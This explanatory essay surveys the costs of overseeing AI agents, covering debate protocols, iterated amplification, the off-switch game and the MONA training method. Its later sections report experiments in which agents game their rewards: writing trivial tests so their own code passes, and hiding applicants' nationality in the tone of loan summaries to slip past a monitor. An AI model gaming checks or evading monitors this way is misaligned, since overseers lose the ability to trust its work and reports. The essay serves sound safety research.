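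Developers can reduce the danger of unusual situations by continuing to sample the agent's decisions after it starts work. Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes involving a person in each decision with a small probability. A related essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, considers systems that learn misleading patterns from their training data. If the overseer keeps labelling a random subset of real decisions and the agent keeps learning from them, the agent is unlikely to go on making predictable mistakes because of those patterns. This protects against repeated small errors much better than against a single disastrous one, which may happen before anyone has labelled anything similar. Developers also have to pay for oversight for as long as the agent is in use, not only during training.

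### Throughput and latency

Besides price, an overseer is limited by its *throughput*, the number of ratings it can produce in a given period, and its *latency*, the time each rating takes to arrive. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that discussions of oversight concentrate too much on actions that no human could ever understand. More often, people could judge any one action if they investigated it for long enough, but the agent takes too many actions for them to investigate each one that thoroughly.

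A project therefore has to set a labour budget for each action, which will be a tiny part of its total budget. In practice, this per-action limit turns oversight from an overhead into a ceiling on the agent's capability. If a reviewer has ten minutes for each change and a brilliant rewrite takes two days to review, she has to reject it or accept it without understanding it, even though the company could easily have spared two days for that one rewrite.

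The best way to spend the budget depends on how much an agent learns from each rating. In the example with d = 0.1, a training run of a million trials needs about 32,000 ratings, or 5,300 hours at ten minutes each. An agent that could learn as much from 10,000 trials would need only about 320 ratings, and the same 5,300 hours would allow more than 16 hours for each. According to the essay, people neglect this possibility. If larger models learn more from each example, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer ratings and put far more work into each. An overseer could then keep a wide oversight margin without a larger budget.

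Hiring more reviewers increases throughput but does little to reduce latency. If an agent finishes a change in five minutes and waits an hour for approval, it is idle 92% of the time. It could fill that time by rotating among thirteen changes, but only if none of them depended on the others. Slow ratings also make training less effective when the agent learns as it goes, because each rating describes the behaviour of an earlier version.

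### What a weak judge can check

The estimator takes the overseer's rating and price as given. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem, gives some idea of how little an overseer might have to do. Most of the relevant results concern debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) models the judge as a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If one agent proposes an answer and the judge checks it unaided, the pair can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. The paper's main theorem is that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom the best possible debate leads to the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem a computer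 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, and researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Bob thinks she is wrong, so she has to state how many are in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. They repeat this on the half he picked, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests to see if it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number, while checking the total without help might mean testing a billion.

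The theorem suggests that agents need not be limited by their judge's ability. In Go, for instance, a novice can't tell whether a move like AlphaGo's move 37 is good, but can watch two strong programs play on from it and count the score. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies. The theorem also gives no estimate of the resources a debate would require.

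The paper considers whether training for debate would make agents weaker. An agent might need more capacity to argue for an answer than to give it, and training with human judges may be much slower than training in a simulation. But ordinary training methods also use auxiliary networks that developers later discard, and looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think. The finished agent can give its answer without holding a debate, so much of the extra work is again confined to training. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would produce agents about as strong as unrestricted ones, but offered this as a hypothesis.

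Later work shows that the judge can do even less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, the judge has to read. Suppose the debate is about the output of a circuit with a million logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits, and then the values of that gate and its two inputs, which take one bit each, for a total of 23. A circuit of a billion gates needs only 33. The paper proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge has to read grows at most logarithmically with the size of the input. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge can't do better than logarithmic growth.

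Alice still has to write down a million values, and the model again gives both debaters unlimited power. Debate reduces the judge's work by giving the agents more to do. This may be an excellent trade, since human time is usually the scarcest resource, but measuring the tax would also require counting the agents' compute.

### What the debaters have to spend

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol meant to let an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper models human judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers that nobody can look inside. For a task that takes T steps, some of which require a human judgement, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, and the judge makes a fixed number of human judgements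 regardless of T. For a task of a million steps the logarithm is about 20, so debate multiplies the agent's work by about 20, apart from an unknown constant factor. For a billion steps it multiplies the work by about 30.

That overhead would be substantial but would grow slowly. It also continues after training, because the two agents still debate each answer, though without human feedback, and the user relies on the answer if the opponent finds no flaw. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, the finished agent can answer alone.

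T is the length of an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, and the agent may need far less time than that to find the answer. Suppose an agent recognises a good chemical process in 1,000 steps but needs a million steps to explain why it is good. The protocol multiplies the million by 20, so the agent does 20,000 times as much work as it would by just answering. Debate therefore lets people check an explanation with little work, but the agent still has to do the work of producing it. If nobody can write an argument that people could check, as with Christiano's action X, the theorem doesn't apply.

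Human judgement also varies from person to person, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to an oracle whose answers are probabilistic. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater estimates a ¾ probability that a human would find a clear flaw in a certain study and leaves the study out. If the other debater objects, the judge asks a group of human raters and checks whether the fraction who see the flaw is close enough to ¾.

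The amount of work this version requires depends on K, which measures how much small changes in human judgements can alter the final answer. The honest debater's work grows as K²T log T, and the number of human judgements grows as K². When K is small, the number of judgements doesn't depend on the length of the task. In the worst case, K is about as large as T and the judge saves no work. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol, taken literally, require about 20 million human judgements to settle one objection. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical system would presumably need far fewer judgements. The theorem also doesn't cover an oracle that answers some questions wrongly, as human raters do.

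Writing out the whole argument avoids a problem with debates that examine only one branch, as in the prime-counting example. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her claims about the ranges must be false. But Bob can't identify a false one without finding a factor, which is practically impossible. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and such arguments arose unplanned in an early experiment with human debaters.

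*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob answer with probabilities instead. If Alice makes a hundred claims and Bob knows that one is false but not which one, he can give each a 1% chance of being false. Alice then has to pick a claim where his probability is clearly wrong, and if she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she gains almost nothing. The paper's theorem bounds how much more computation Bob needs than Alice. The bound is proportional to q × 2³𐞥 and to 1/η², where q is the number of claims in each round and η is the error that the protocol tolerates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem in July 2026 after finding an error in their definition of stability.

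The bound rises steeply with the number of claims per round. The first factor is 128 for two claims and about 164,000 for five, and each additional claim multiplies it by more than eight. An honest Alice needs an argument that is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about individual claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. The paper's example is a drug that works in two thirds of the published studies, where a few bad studies wouldn't change the verdict. But this evidence is stable because there are many separate studies, and weighing thirty of them in a single round would make the first factor larger than 10²⁷. The theorem shows that this much computation is enough, not that Bob needs it, so a better method may require much less.

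The protocol rejects a correct argument if it has no stable form. The overseer therefore loses some good answers in order to avoid accepting bad ones, like the reviewer who rejects every rewrite she can't follow. Here, though, we can at least tell from the theory which good answers are lost. They are the ones that depend on a delicate combination of claims, each somewhat uncertain.

### Doing without an opponent

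Debate needs two agents of similar ability, at least one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask when one untrusted agent can prove its answer to a weak overseer. Their main condition is that the answer is robust to errors in the human judgements behind it. If up to 1% of those judgements can be wrong without changing the answer, the overseer needs to make roughly 100 judgements herself, up to a constant factor. For a contract that involves 100,000 judgements, this could remove nearly all of the human work. Developers can make some tasks more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, though this increases the number of judgements behind the answer.

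Without some condition of this kind, no method is efficient. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single agent can't efficiently prove every answer that depends on an oracle. If one wrong judgement is always enough to change the result, the overseer has to check every judgement. Security is often like this, since one bad line of code in 100,000 can let an intruder in. If a second agent finds the bad line, the overseer only has to check that line, so the choice between the two methods depends on whether the second agent can find a flaw more easily than the overseer can.

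### How much communication agreement takes

All these protocols assume that the agents can predict human judgements well. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree. Each party starts with different beliefs about a task, and they exchange messages until their estimates of how good the outcome is differ by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. (This ε is a tolerance, not the share of trials that an overseer rates.)

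For one person, one AI system and one task with D possible states, Nayebi proves that a number of messages proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²) is enough to reach agreement, where ε is the tolerance and δ is the failure probability. If both are 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But if 30 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the task, D is about a billion. The D term is there because the parties begin with different beliefs. An earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows that the number of messages doesn't depend on D when they start with the same beliefs.

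Nayebi concludes that alignment is impractical when the number of states grows exponentially. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because it shows how many messages are sufficient, not how many are necessary. The proven minimum is much smaller. For M tasks and N participants, some problems require a number of bits at least proportional to MN² log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance. With one person, one system, one task and a tolerance of 0.01, the logarithm is less than 7. The bounds for a single task therefore leave a very wide range, from a few bits to a billion messages.

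The lower bound is more informative when there are many tasks. It grows in direct proportion to their number, so a million unrelated tasks need at least a million times as much communication as one. This limits what Christiano can mean by a fixed addition, since the oversight has to cover every separate matter on which the agent needs to learn what people want. But Nayebi's proof uses tasks that have nothing in common. To the extent that real tasks overlap, the communication needed grows more slowly. For example, a person who has explained what makes one program readable doesn't have to start again for the next. Nayebi's main bounds also assume ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power. With limited reasoners and noisy messages, the upper bounds become exponentially worse. The model also allows questions to people to cost more than questions to AI systems.

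### When deferring costs nothing

The clearest case of a zero tax comes from the *off-switch game*, in which an AI assistant can act immediately, wait for a person's permission, or switch itself off, and the assistant and the person receive the same payoff. In the original version, the person is rational and knows everything relevant, so the assistant loses nothing by waiting. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues allow each side to have information the other lacks. They prove that the assistant can still always wait without loss if its observations add nothing to what the person knows, even when the person doesn't know everything. This condition is a version of the requirement that the overseer know whatever the agent knows.

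Their example shows what happens otherwise. A person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows only whether the code it has written suits 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
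| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code gives 0. If the assistant always asks but can't describe its code, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running it gives −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where running it gives +2. The overall average is then 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code immediately, since old code loses at most 1. A rule that the assistant must always ask therefore loses 43% of the achievable payoff.

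If the assistant could tell her which code it had written, she would allow only the two good combinations, and always asking would earn an average of 2. That one bit of information would remove the tax and make the pair better off than when the assistant acts alone. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but a partial improvement can lead the best assistant to ask less often. Developers who want an agent to defer therefore can't assume that every improvement in the overseer's information will make it defer more.

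The game also assumes that asking takes no time or attention. Suppose instead that each question reduces the payoff by c because of the delay and attention it requires. With the fully informed person, always asking yields 2 − c, while asking only about new code yields 1.75 − c/2. Always asking is therefore the worse policy when c exceeds 0.5, even though the person knows everything the assistant knows.

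## Experiments with overseers built from copies of the agent

A moving bound needs an overseer that improves whenever the agent does. One way to get one is to build it from copies of the agent. In *iterated amplification*, also called iterated distillation and amplification, a person, or a simple procedure standing in for one, works with several copies of the current agent, and together they form the overseer. The next version of the agent learns from this overseer, and copies of that version then join the person to form the next overseer.

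### One round of the loop

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of protecting a large computer network. The job is too big for one person to do or judge, but a person can tell whether a single log line looks suspicious, and can split the job into considering possible attacks on the servers, possible attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact.

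At first the agent answers at random, so the overseer is no better than the person alone. The agent learns from the person to do the smallest tasks, such as judging one log line. In the amplification step, the person takes a slightly larger task, such as an hour of logs, splits it up, gives the parts to copies of the agent and combines their answers. In the distillation step, the agent trains to give the combined answer directly. Each copy can then handle an hour of logs, so the person can move on to a day. In the notation of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the agent M trains to imitate Amp(M), a person answering questions with M's help. In one version, Amp(M) also inspects M whenever the training target changes.

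In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique by Yudkowsky, Christiano explains that if the overseer splits tasks very inefficiently, the main effect is to increase the number of rounds needed. But each round must gain more ability through amplification than it loses through distillation, because an agent that imitates its overseer imperfectly ends up somewhat worse than the overseer. If amplification raises ability by 10% and distillation then loses 5% of the result, each round gains 4.5%, and ability doubles in about 16 rounds. If distillation loses 10%, the agent gets 1% worse each round.

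### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the loop on five small computing problems. The agent was a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained from scratch. A hand-written procedure took the person's place. It could look up single facts about a problem, always correctly, but had to send everything else to the agent.

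One task is to work out where one of 64 items will be after, say, 40 shuffles that all follow the same fixed rule. The procedure has one copy of the agent work out where the item will be after 20 shuffles, then has another work out where an item starting from that position will be after 20 more. The procedure splits the other tasks in similar ways.

| Task | How the procedure splits a question | Calls to the procedure |
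|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Find the position halfway through, then continue from there | 7,000 |
| Value of a variable in a list of definitions | Look up its definition, then ask for the two values it depends on | 6,000 |
| Label of the group a point belongs to | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path between two points | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
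| Sum over all entries that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

The shortest-path procedure can also improve answers without making the question smaller. To find the first step, it takes one neighbouring point suggested by the agent and another that is either suggested by the agent or chosen at random. The agent then judges which of the two is closer to the destination. An agent can improve this way even if it is only slightly better at comparing steps than at proposing them.

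Four processes ran at the same time. In the first, the procedure answered sample questions with the agent's help. In the second, another model learned to predict how the procedure split questions and combined answers. In the third, this model took the procedure's place and worked with copies of the agent to produce a much larger set of answers. In the fourth, the agent trained on those answers. Training began with problems of size 8 and moved up a size each time the agent matched at least 85% of its overseer's answers, until it reached size 64.

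For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on the correct answers. The paper reports that amplification solved the tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown". It plots accuracy during training but doesn't list final scores. Amplification took modestly more training steps than this baseline and about twice as much computation per question. If "modestly more" meant 20%, amplification would use 2.4 times the baseline's compute, a compute tax of 140%. It took no extra calendar time, because one machine produced the overseer's answers while another trained the agent.

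Christiano had guessed that society could cope with aligned AI that cost twice as much as the alternative, so this result is near the limit of what he considered tolerable. In his replies to Yudkowsky, he called even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky was more lenient and wanted a slowdown closer to 20 times than to a million times.

The factor of two depends on how often the agent can reuse each answer. Producing an answer took three to ten calls to the agent and the predictor. The agent then trained on that answer about ten times, which took about as much computation as producing it. If the agent could use each answer only once, the total computation would be about 11 times that of training alone. The network also worked through each problem once and then answered dozens of questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. A task in which every subquestion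 requires its own reading would lose this speedup.

Amplification used far less expert input than ordinary training. The table shows that it never needed more than 24,000 calls to the procedure, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. If people had to supply both, the bounded agent would need hundreds of times less human labour, and the tax might well be negative. Christiano and colleagues expect real tasks to need many more examples of splitting, but they still expect splitting to be easier to learn than the whole task.

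On the shuffling task, the agent was always less accurate than its overseer, as intended. The overseer was in turn slightly less accurate than the agent had been on questions half as hard, because it needed two correct answers from the agent for each of its own. If each round of training spoiled 1% of answers at random, and the agent passed on every error, the errors would compound until it got only 73% of the hardest shuffling questions right. A network can learn the underlying pattern despite scattered mistakes in its training data, which may be why the real agents did so well.

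The overseer's higher accuracy doesn't show that it knew what the agent knew. The trained agent no longer splits questions, and Christiano and colleagues note that it may solve them in a completely different way from the question-splitting procedure. The experiments also had no human overseer, no rewards and no agent with a reason to mislead anyone. They measured only part of the tax, the loss from learning without correct answers, and did so on problems where correct answers exist.

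### AlphaGo Zero as an agent and its overseer

In October 2017, Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* discussed a much stronger system with the same structure, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that learned entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds a much better move than the network's first choice. The network then trains to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, which makes the next search stronger. The network alone corresponds to the agent, and the network with search corresponds to its overseer.

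In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated their network with and without search after 40 days of training. They used Elo, a scale on which the difference between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone scored 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search it scored 5,185. By the usual formula, a player 2,130 points behind would win about one game in 210,000.

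This overstates the margin during training. The search had 5 seconds per move in the rating games, but only about 0.4 seconds, enough for 1,600 simulated continuations, in the training games of an earlier three-day run. Even so, the agent did not come close to its overseer's strength after weeks of imitating it.

As a comparison with a fixed bound, Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which imitated an improving overseer, was beating it within 24 hours of training.

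The overseer's search accounted for nearly all the computation, more than 99% by a rough estimate. In the three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games. If a game lasts about 200 moves and each simulation needs one evaluation by the network, the search made about 1.6 trillion evaluations. Training the network on 1.4 billion positions would take as much compute as about 4 billion evaluations, assuming three per position. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) also treats self-play compute as proportional to the number of simulations per move, so doubling the simulations doubles the compute.

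DeepMind used search because it made the program stronger, and a rival with no interest in safety would have used it too, so its enormous overhead is not an alignment tax. When building an overseer from copies of the agent is already the best way to gain ability, the unbounded baseline has the same overseer, and oversight could add almost no overhead. It would add more if safety required a different overseer from the one that teaches fastest, such as one that a person could follow.

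### Trading training for search

A developer could be at a disadvantage after training if its finished agent had to act without search while rivals kept using it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra training would make up for the lack of search in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the same general method as AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and varied how much they searched when playing.

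On the largest board, ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search at the same Elo. At that rate, a network that plays without search needs about 34 times as much training to match one that searches 64 positions per move. Replacing a search of 1,600 positions would take more than 500 times as much training, although results from a small Hex board are a poor guide to Go. Distillation makes an agent fast, but matching the overseer it learned from can take far more training. Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often people use the agent, because a developer trains it once but search uses compute on every move.

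Jones's results also indicate roughly how a compute tax affects performance. Until play becomes nearly perfect, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 Elo, and a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. A Hex program trained under a 100% compute tax would therefore lose about two thirds of its games against an untaxed rival with the same budget. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* found that Elo also rises with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago, until play is optimal. Near that point the tax hardly matters, since both programs play almost perfectly.

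### Yudkowsky's objection to the analogy

Yudkowsky objected that errors don't build up in AlphaGo's training loop because Go has a clearly defined objective. The rules determine who won however bad the network's judgement is, and training corrects the network accordingly. A person combining answers from copies of an agent has no such rule to check the result against.

His counterexample is a Go-playing network that finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, runs the first network from that state, and trains the second to predict the new result. This loop resembles amplification and distillation, but it stops improving if running the original network longer would eventually stop improving its moves. Without an outside measure, the developer can't tell that the loop has stalled.

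Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time to think. The dispute is therefore about whether human judgement keeps improving with more thought or settles on a mistake.

In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner made a point similar to Yudkowsky's. Somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so the search always receives some true information. Steiner later decided the analogy was closer than it had seemed, because splitting a task serves the same function as the search tree. Christiano still accepted that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than amplification in general, and said this was part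 of the reason for the 2018 experiments.

Those experiments partly answer the objection. The agent never saw a score or a correct answer to a hard question, and training remained stable. But the loop relied on single-fact lookups that were always right and on sound rules for combining answers. A person may get both wrong, and the agent would then learn those errors.

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, suggests a less demanding condition: distillation can do some damage as long as the next round of amplification repairs it. If AlphaGo Zero's network overvalues a losing position, the search at first steers towards it, but then finds that the continuations are bad and corrects the value. This correction is automatic in Go, but in Christiano's scheme the human overseer has to notice that something has gone wrong, so the effort of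 repair depends on how carefully she has to look.

Yudkowsky also doubted that small pieces of work add up to deep understanding. He imagined agents that know only arithmetic and could learn algebra within a day before stopping, and asked how any number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. Christiano thought people could learn to break such a task into tiny pieces and hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. Asked two years later, he was happy with the progress overall but called it "much slower than I had hoped".

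Another commenter thought that large teams of scientists working for a week each could probably reproduce any human discovery, but doubted that any number working for ten minutes each could. A 40-hour week is 240 times as long as a ten-minute shift, so with week-long shifts each example of human work for the agent to learn from would cost 240 times as much.

A commenter called Ofer guessed how much longer OpenAI would need to build a generally capable agent with a safe form of this method than by the fastest route. He assumed that every distillation step used only supervised learning and whatever made it safe. He gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% at most ten times as long, and 60% at most 100 times as long. He knew of no strong evidence either way, but his guesses show that an informed reader could expect a much larger slowdown than the "modest slowdown" of the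 toy tasks.

### Related tests with language models

Recent experiments have tried parts of the loop on language models. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), each generation of a model attempts planning problems, and the next generation trains on the plans that worked, including those from earlier generations. Later generations build on simple plans to find harder ones, much as amplification builds on easy answers. But the experiment uses an outside check to determine whether each plan works, so its results don't address the cost of relying on an overseer's judgement.

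*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) does rely on an evaluator's judgement. The evaluator answers questions such as whether an answer is correct or its reasoning is consistent, and the model's reward is the probability the evaluator gives to a positive verdict. This training matched training on correct answers in accuracy and in the number of examples needed. As in the 2018 work, training without correct answers reduced performance little, this time with language models and rewards. However, the method doesn't split tasks among copies of the agent, and the number of examples doesn't account for the compute used to run the evaluator.

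*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) tested how far a model can improve by training on its own work when an exact checker grades every answer. The model wrote small programs that transform text strings. It improved steadily each round, but the gains did not accelerate. In every training run, the original model overtook the trained one when both had many attempts at each problem and needed only one success. Training had made rare solutions more common without adding new ones.

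The original model, given many attempts and a checker, is a kind of amplified overseer, and the trained agent never exceeded what that overseer could already do. Yudkowsky's crisp objective was present throughout, so such an objective can keep training aimed at the right goal without making the agent much more capable. AlphaGo Zero had both a crisp objective and a search that grew stronger as the network improved. A developer who amplifies a language model only by sampling it more often may therefore reach a capability ceiling that doesn't depend on whether a person understands the answers.

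## Experiments that reward only plans the overseer endorses

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens every action that led to a reward, including actions from many steps earlier. An agent can therefore learn to spend its first steps making a later reward easier to get, for example by weakening the checks on its work. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) is a training method that stops later rewards from strengthening earlier actions. The paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. A MONA agent is in much the same position as an agent under the software company's review rule, so the comparison is fairly direct evidence of how much performance an agent loses under such a rule.

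### How MONA works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to pick the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the next steps, E means the expected value, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can give distant rewards less weight. A MONA agent instead maximises

I(s, a) + A(s, a)

where I is the immediate reward and A is an approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Later rewards don't appear in the formula, so any foresight in the training signal has to come from the overseer. As with Christiano's approval-directed agents, the agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer sees the use of each step.

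Suppose the coding agent can either repair a fault or change the logging system so that future faults don't show. The reviewer rates the repair 0.8 and the logging change 0.5. The agent can expect a further reward of 0.6 after the repair and 1.0 after the logging change. Ordinary training adds the rating to the later reward, so it favours the logging change, 1.5 to 1.4. MONA counts only the rating, so it favours the repair, 0.8 to 0.5. This works even if the reviewer doesn't realise that the logging change hides faults, as long as she thinks it less useful than the repair. But if the second option were a rewrite she couldn't follow, and the later reward of 1.0 were for a program that really was better, MONA would still train the agent to choose the repair, and the improvement would be lost.

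Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if controlling that thing directly could raise the agent's score. An ordinary agent has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has them only over the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by making an action look better than it is. MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, which needs at least two actions that achieve nothing separately. It does not prevent hacks that fit into a single action, such as flattering a user in one reply.

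Two more theorems concern performance. If the overseer's approval equals the future reward an ideal agent would earn, MONA produces an ideal agent and the tax is zero. If approval instead equals the future reward a human expert would earn by taking over after the action, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it can choose, from many actions, the one the expert rates highest.

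Both theorems measure performance by the reward the developers wrote down. If that reward has a loophole, the ideal agent uses it, and an overseer who approves whatever would increase the ideal agent's reward will endorse the hack. The zero-tax result therefore gives no protection in the cases MONA was designed for.

### Move 37 and the accepted loss

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA agents will not learn strategies that are excellent but incomprehensible. They think AlphaGo's move 37, for example, would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA.

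The example may make the loss look larger than it is. In the podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), the host Daniel Filan, who follows computer Go, tells Lindner, one of MONA's designers, that people didn't dismiss AlphaGo's move for long. Lee Sedol thought hard about it when he returned to the board, and commentators found it unusual but began to see the point. Filan guesses that a top professional might have rated it highly at the time, though a good amateur would not. Some opening moves from Go programs puzzled people more, but even those often made sense after about ten more moves, in a game of about 200. If Filan is right, an overseer with a modest amount of search could see the value of many moves that it would reject without search.

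Filan proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur, or of a program that plays like one, and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes. Lindner liked the idea and thought open-source Go programs made it feasible. The experiment would measure the alignment tax almost directly. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so none of the gap between this program and one rewarded for winning could come from reward hacking. Researchers could convert that gap into compute using curves like those Jones measured for Hex.

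Lindner doesn't claim that MONA can match training on outcomes when the reward is reliable. He hopes for agents well above human level and good enough to automate research, because people can judge many ideas they would never have thought of. For example, he often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea that he would not have had.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train existing systems with MONA. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm, so better monitoring should come first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. The advice concerns agents that take many steps. Lindner points out that developers already train chatbots in roughly this way by rewarding each reply separately based on human ratings.

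MONA at least doesn't require developers to use a weaker agent. A reader commenting on a companion post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, suggested that a trusted weaker model could act on advice from a stronger one. The reply was that this would be a larger alignment tax than MONA, because only the smaller model could then work as an agent, whereas developers can apply MONA to their most capable model.

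### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment represents a developer who can't fully check an agent's work and relies on the agent for part of the evaluation. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem and writes ten tests for it. A second copy of the model rates whether each test is valid and correct, but isn't told to check whether the tests cover the whole problem. The agent then writes a program. Its reward for this step is mainly the share of its own tests that the program passes, with a small penalty for long programs.

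Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training let the reward for the program influence how the agent wrote its tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. In ten training runs of each kind, the MONA agents earned less reward on average but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. A developer who looked only at the training reward would conclude that MONA had made the agent worse at programming.

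Filan wondered why MONA worked here, since trivial tests are correct and an overseer who cared only about correctness would rate them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner thought the rating model probably scored broader tests higher, even without instructions to do so, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA's success may therefore have depended on this slight preference. Lindner considers it realistic because a person would also find ten copies of one test odd.

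The length penalty helped too, since without it either agent could have passed good tests with a program that listed the expected answer to each one, which is a single-step hack. The researchers had also told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to improve it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much MONA would reduce the performance of an agent working at its full ability.

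### Gains that the developer has forbidden

In the second experiment, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the summary. The developer doesn't want nationality to affect the decision, so a monitor penalises any summary that mentions or hints at it. In the synthetic data, the applicant's cash flow predicts the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

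The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent came close to a perfect 1. The monitor found almost nothing wrong with the ordinary agent's summaries, but that agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

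On the training reward, MONA scores about 0.6 points lower than an ordinary agent, a gap of 60% of the achievable score. The whole gap comes from information that the agent was not supposed to use, so a fairer baseline would be an ordinary agent without access to nationality. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind, a model trained on the same task with the loophole removed.

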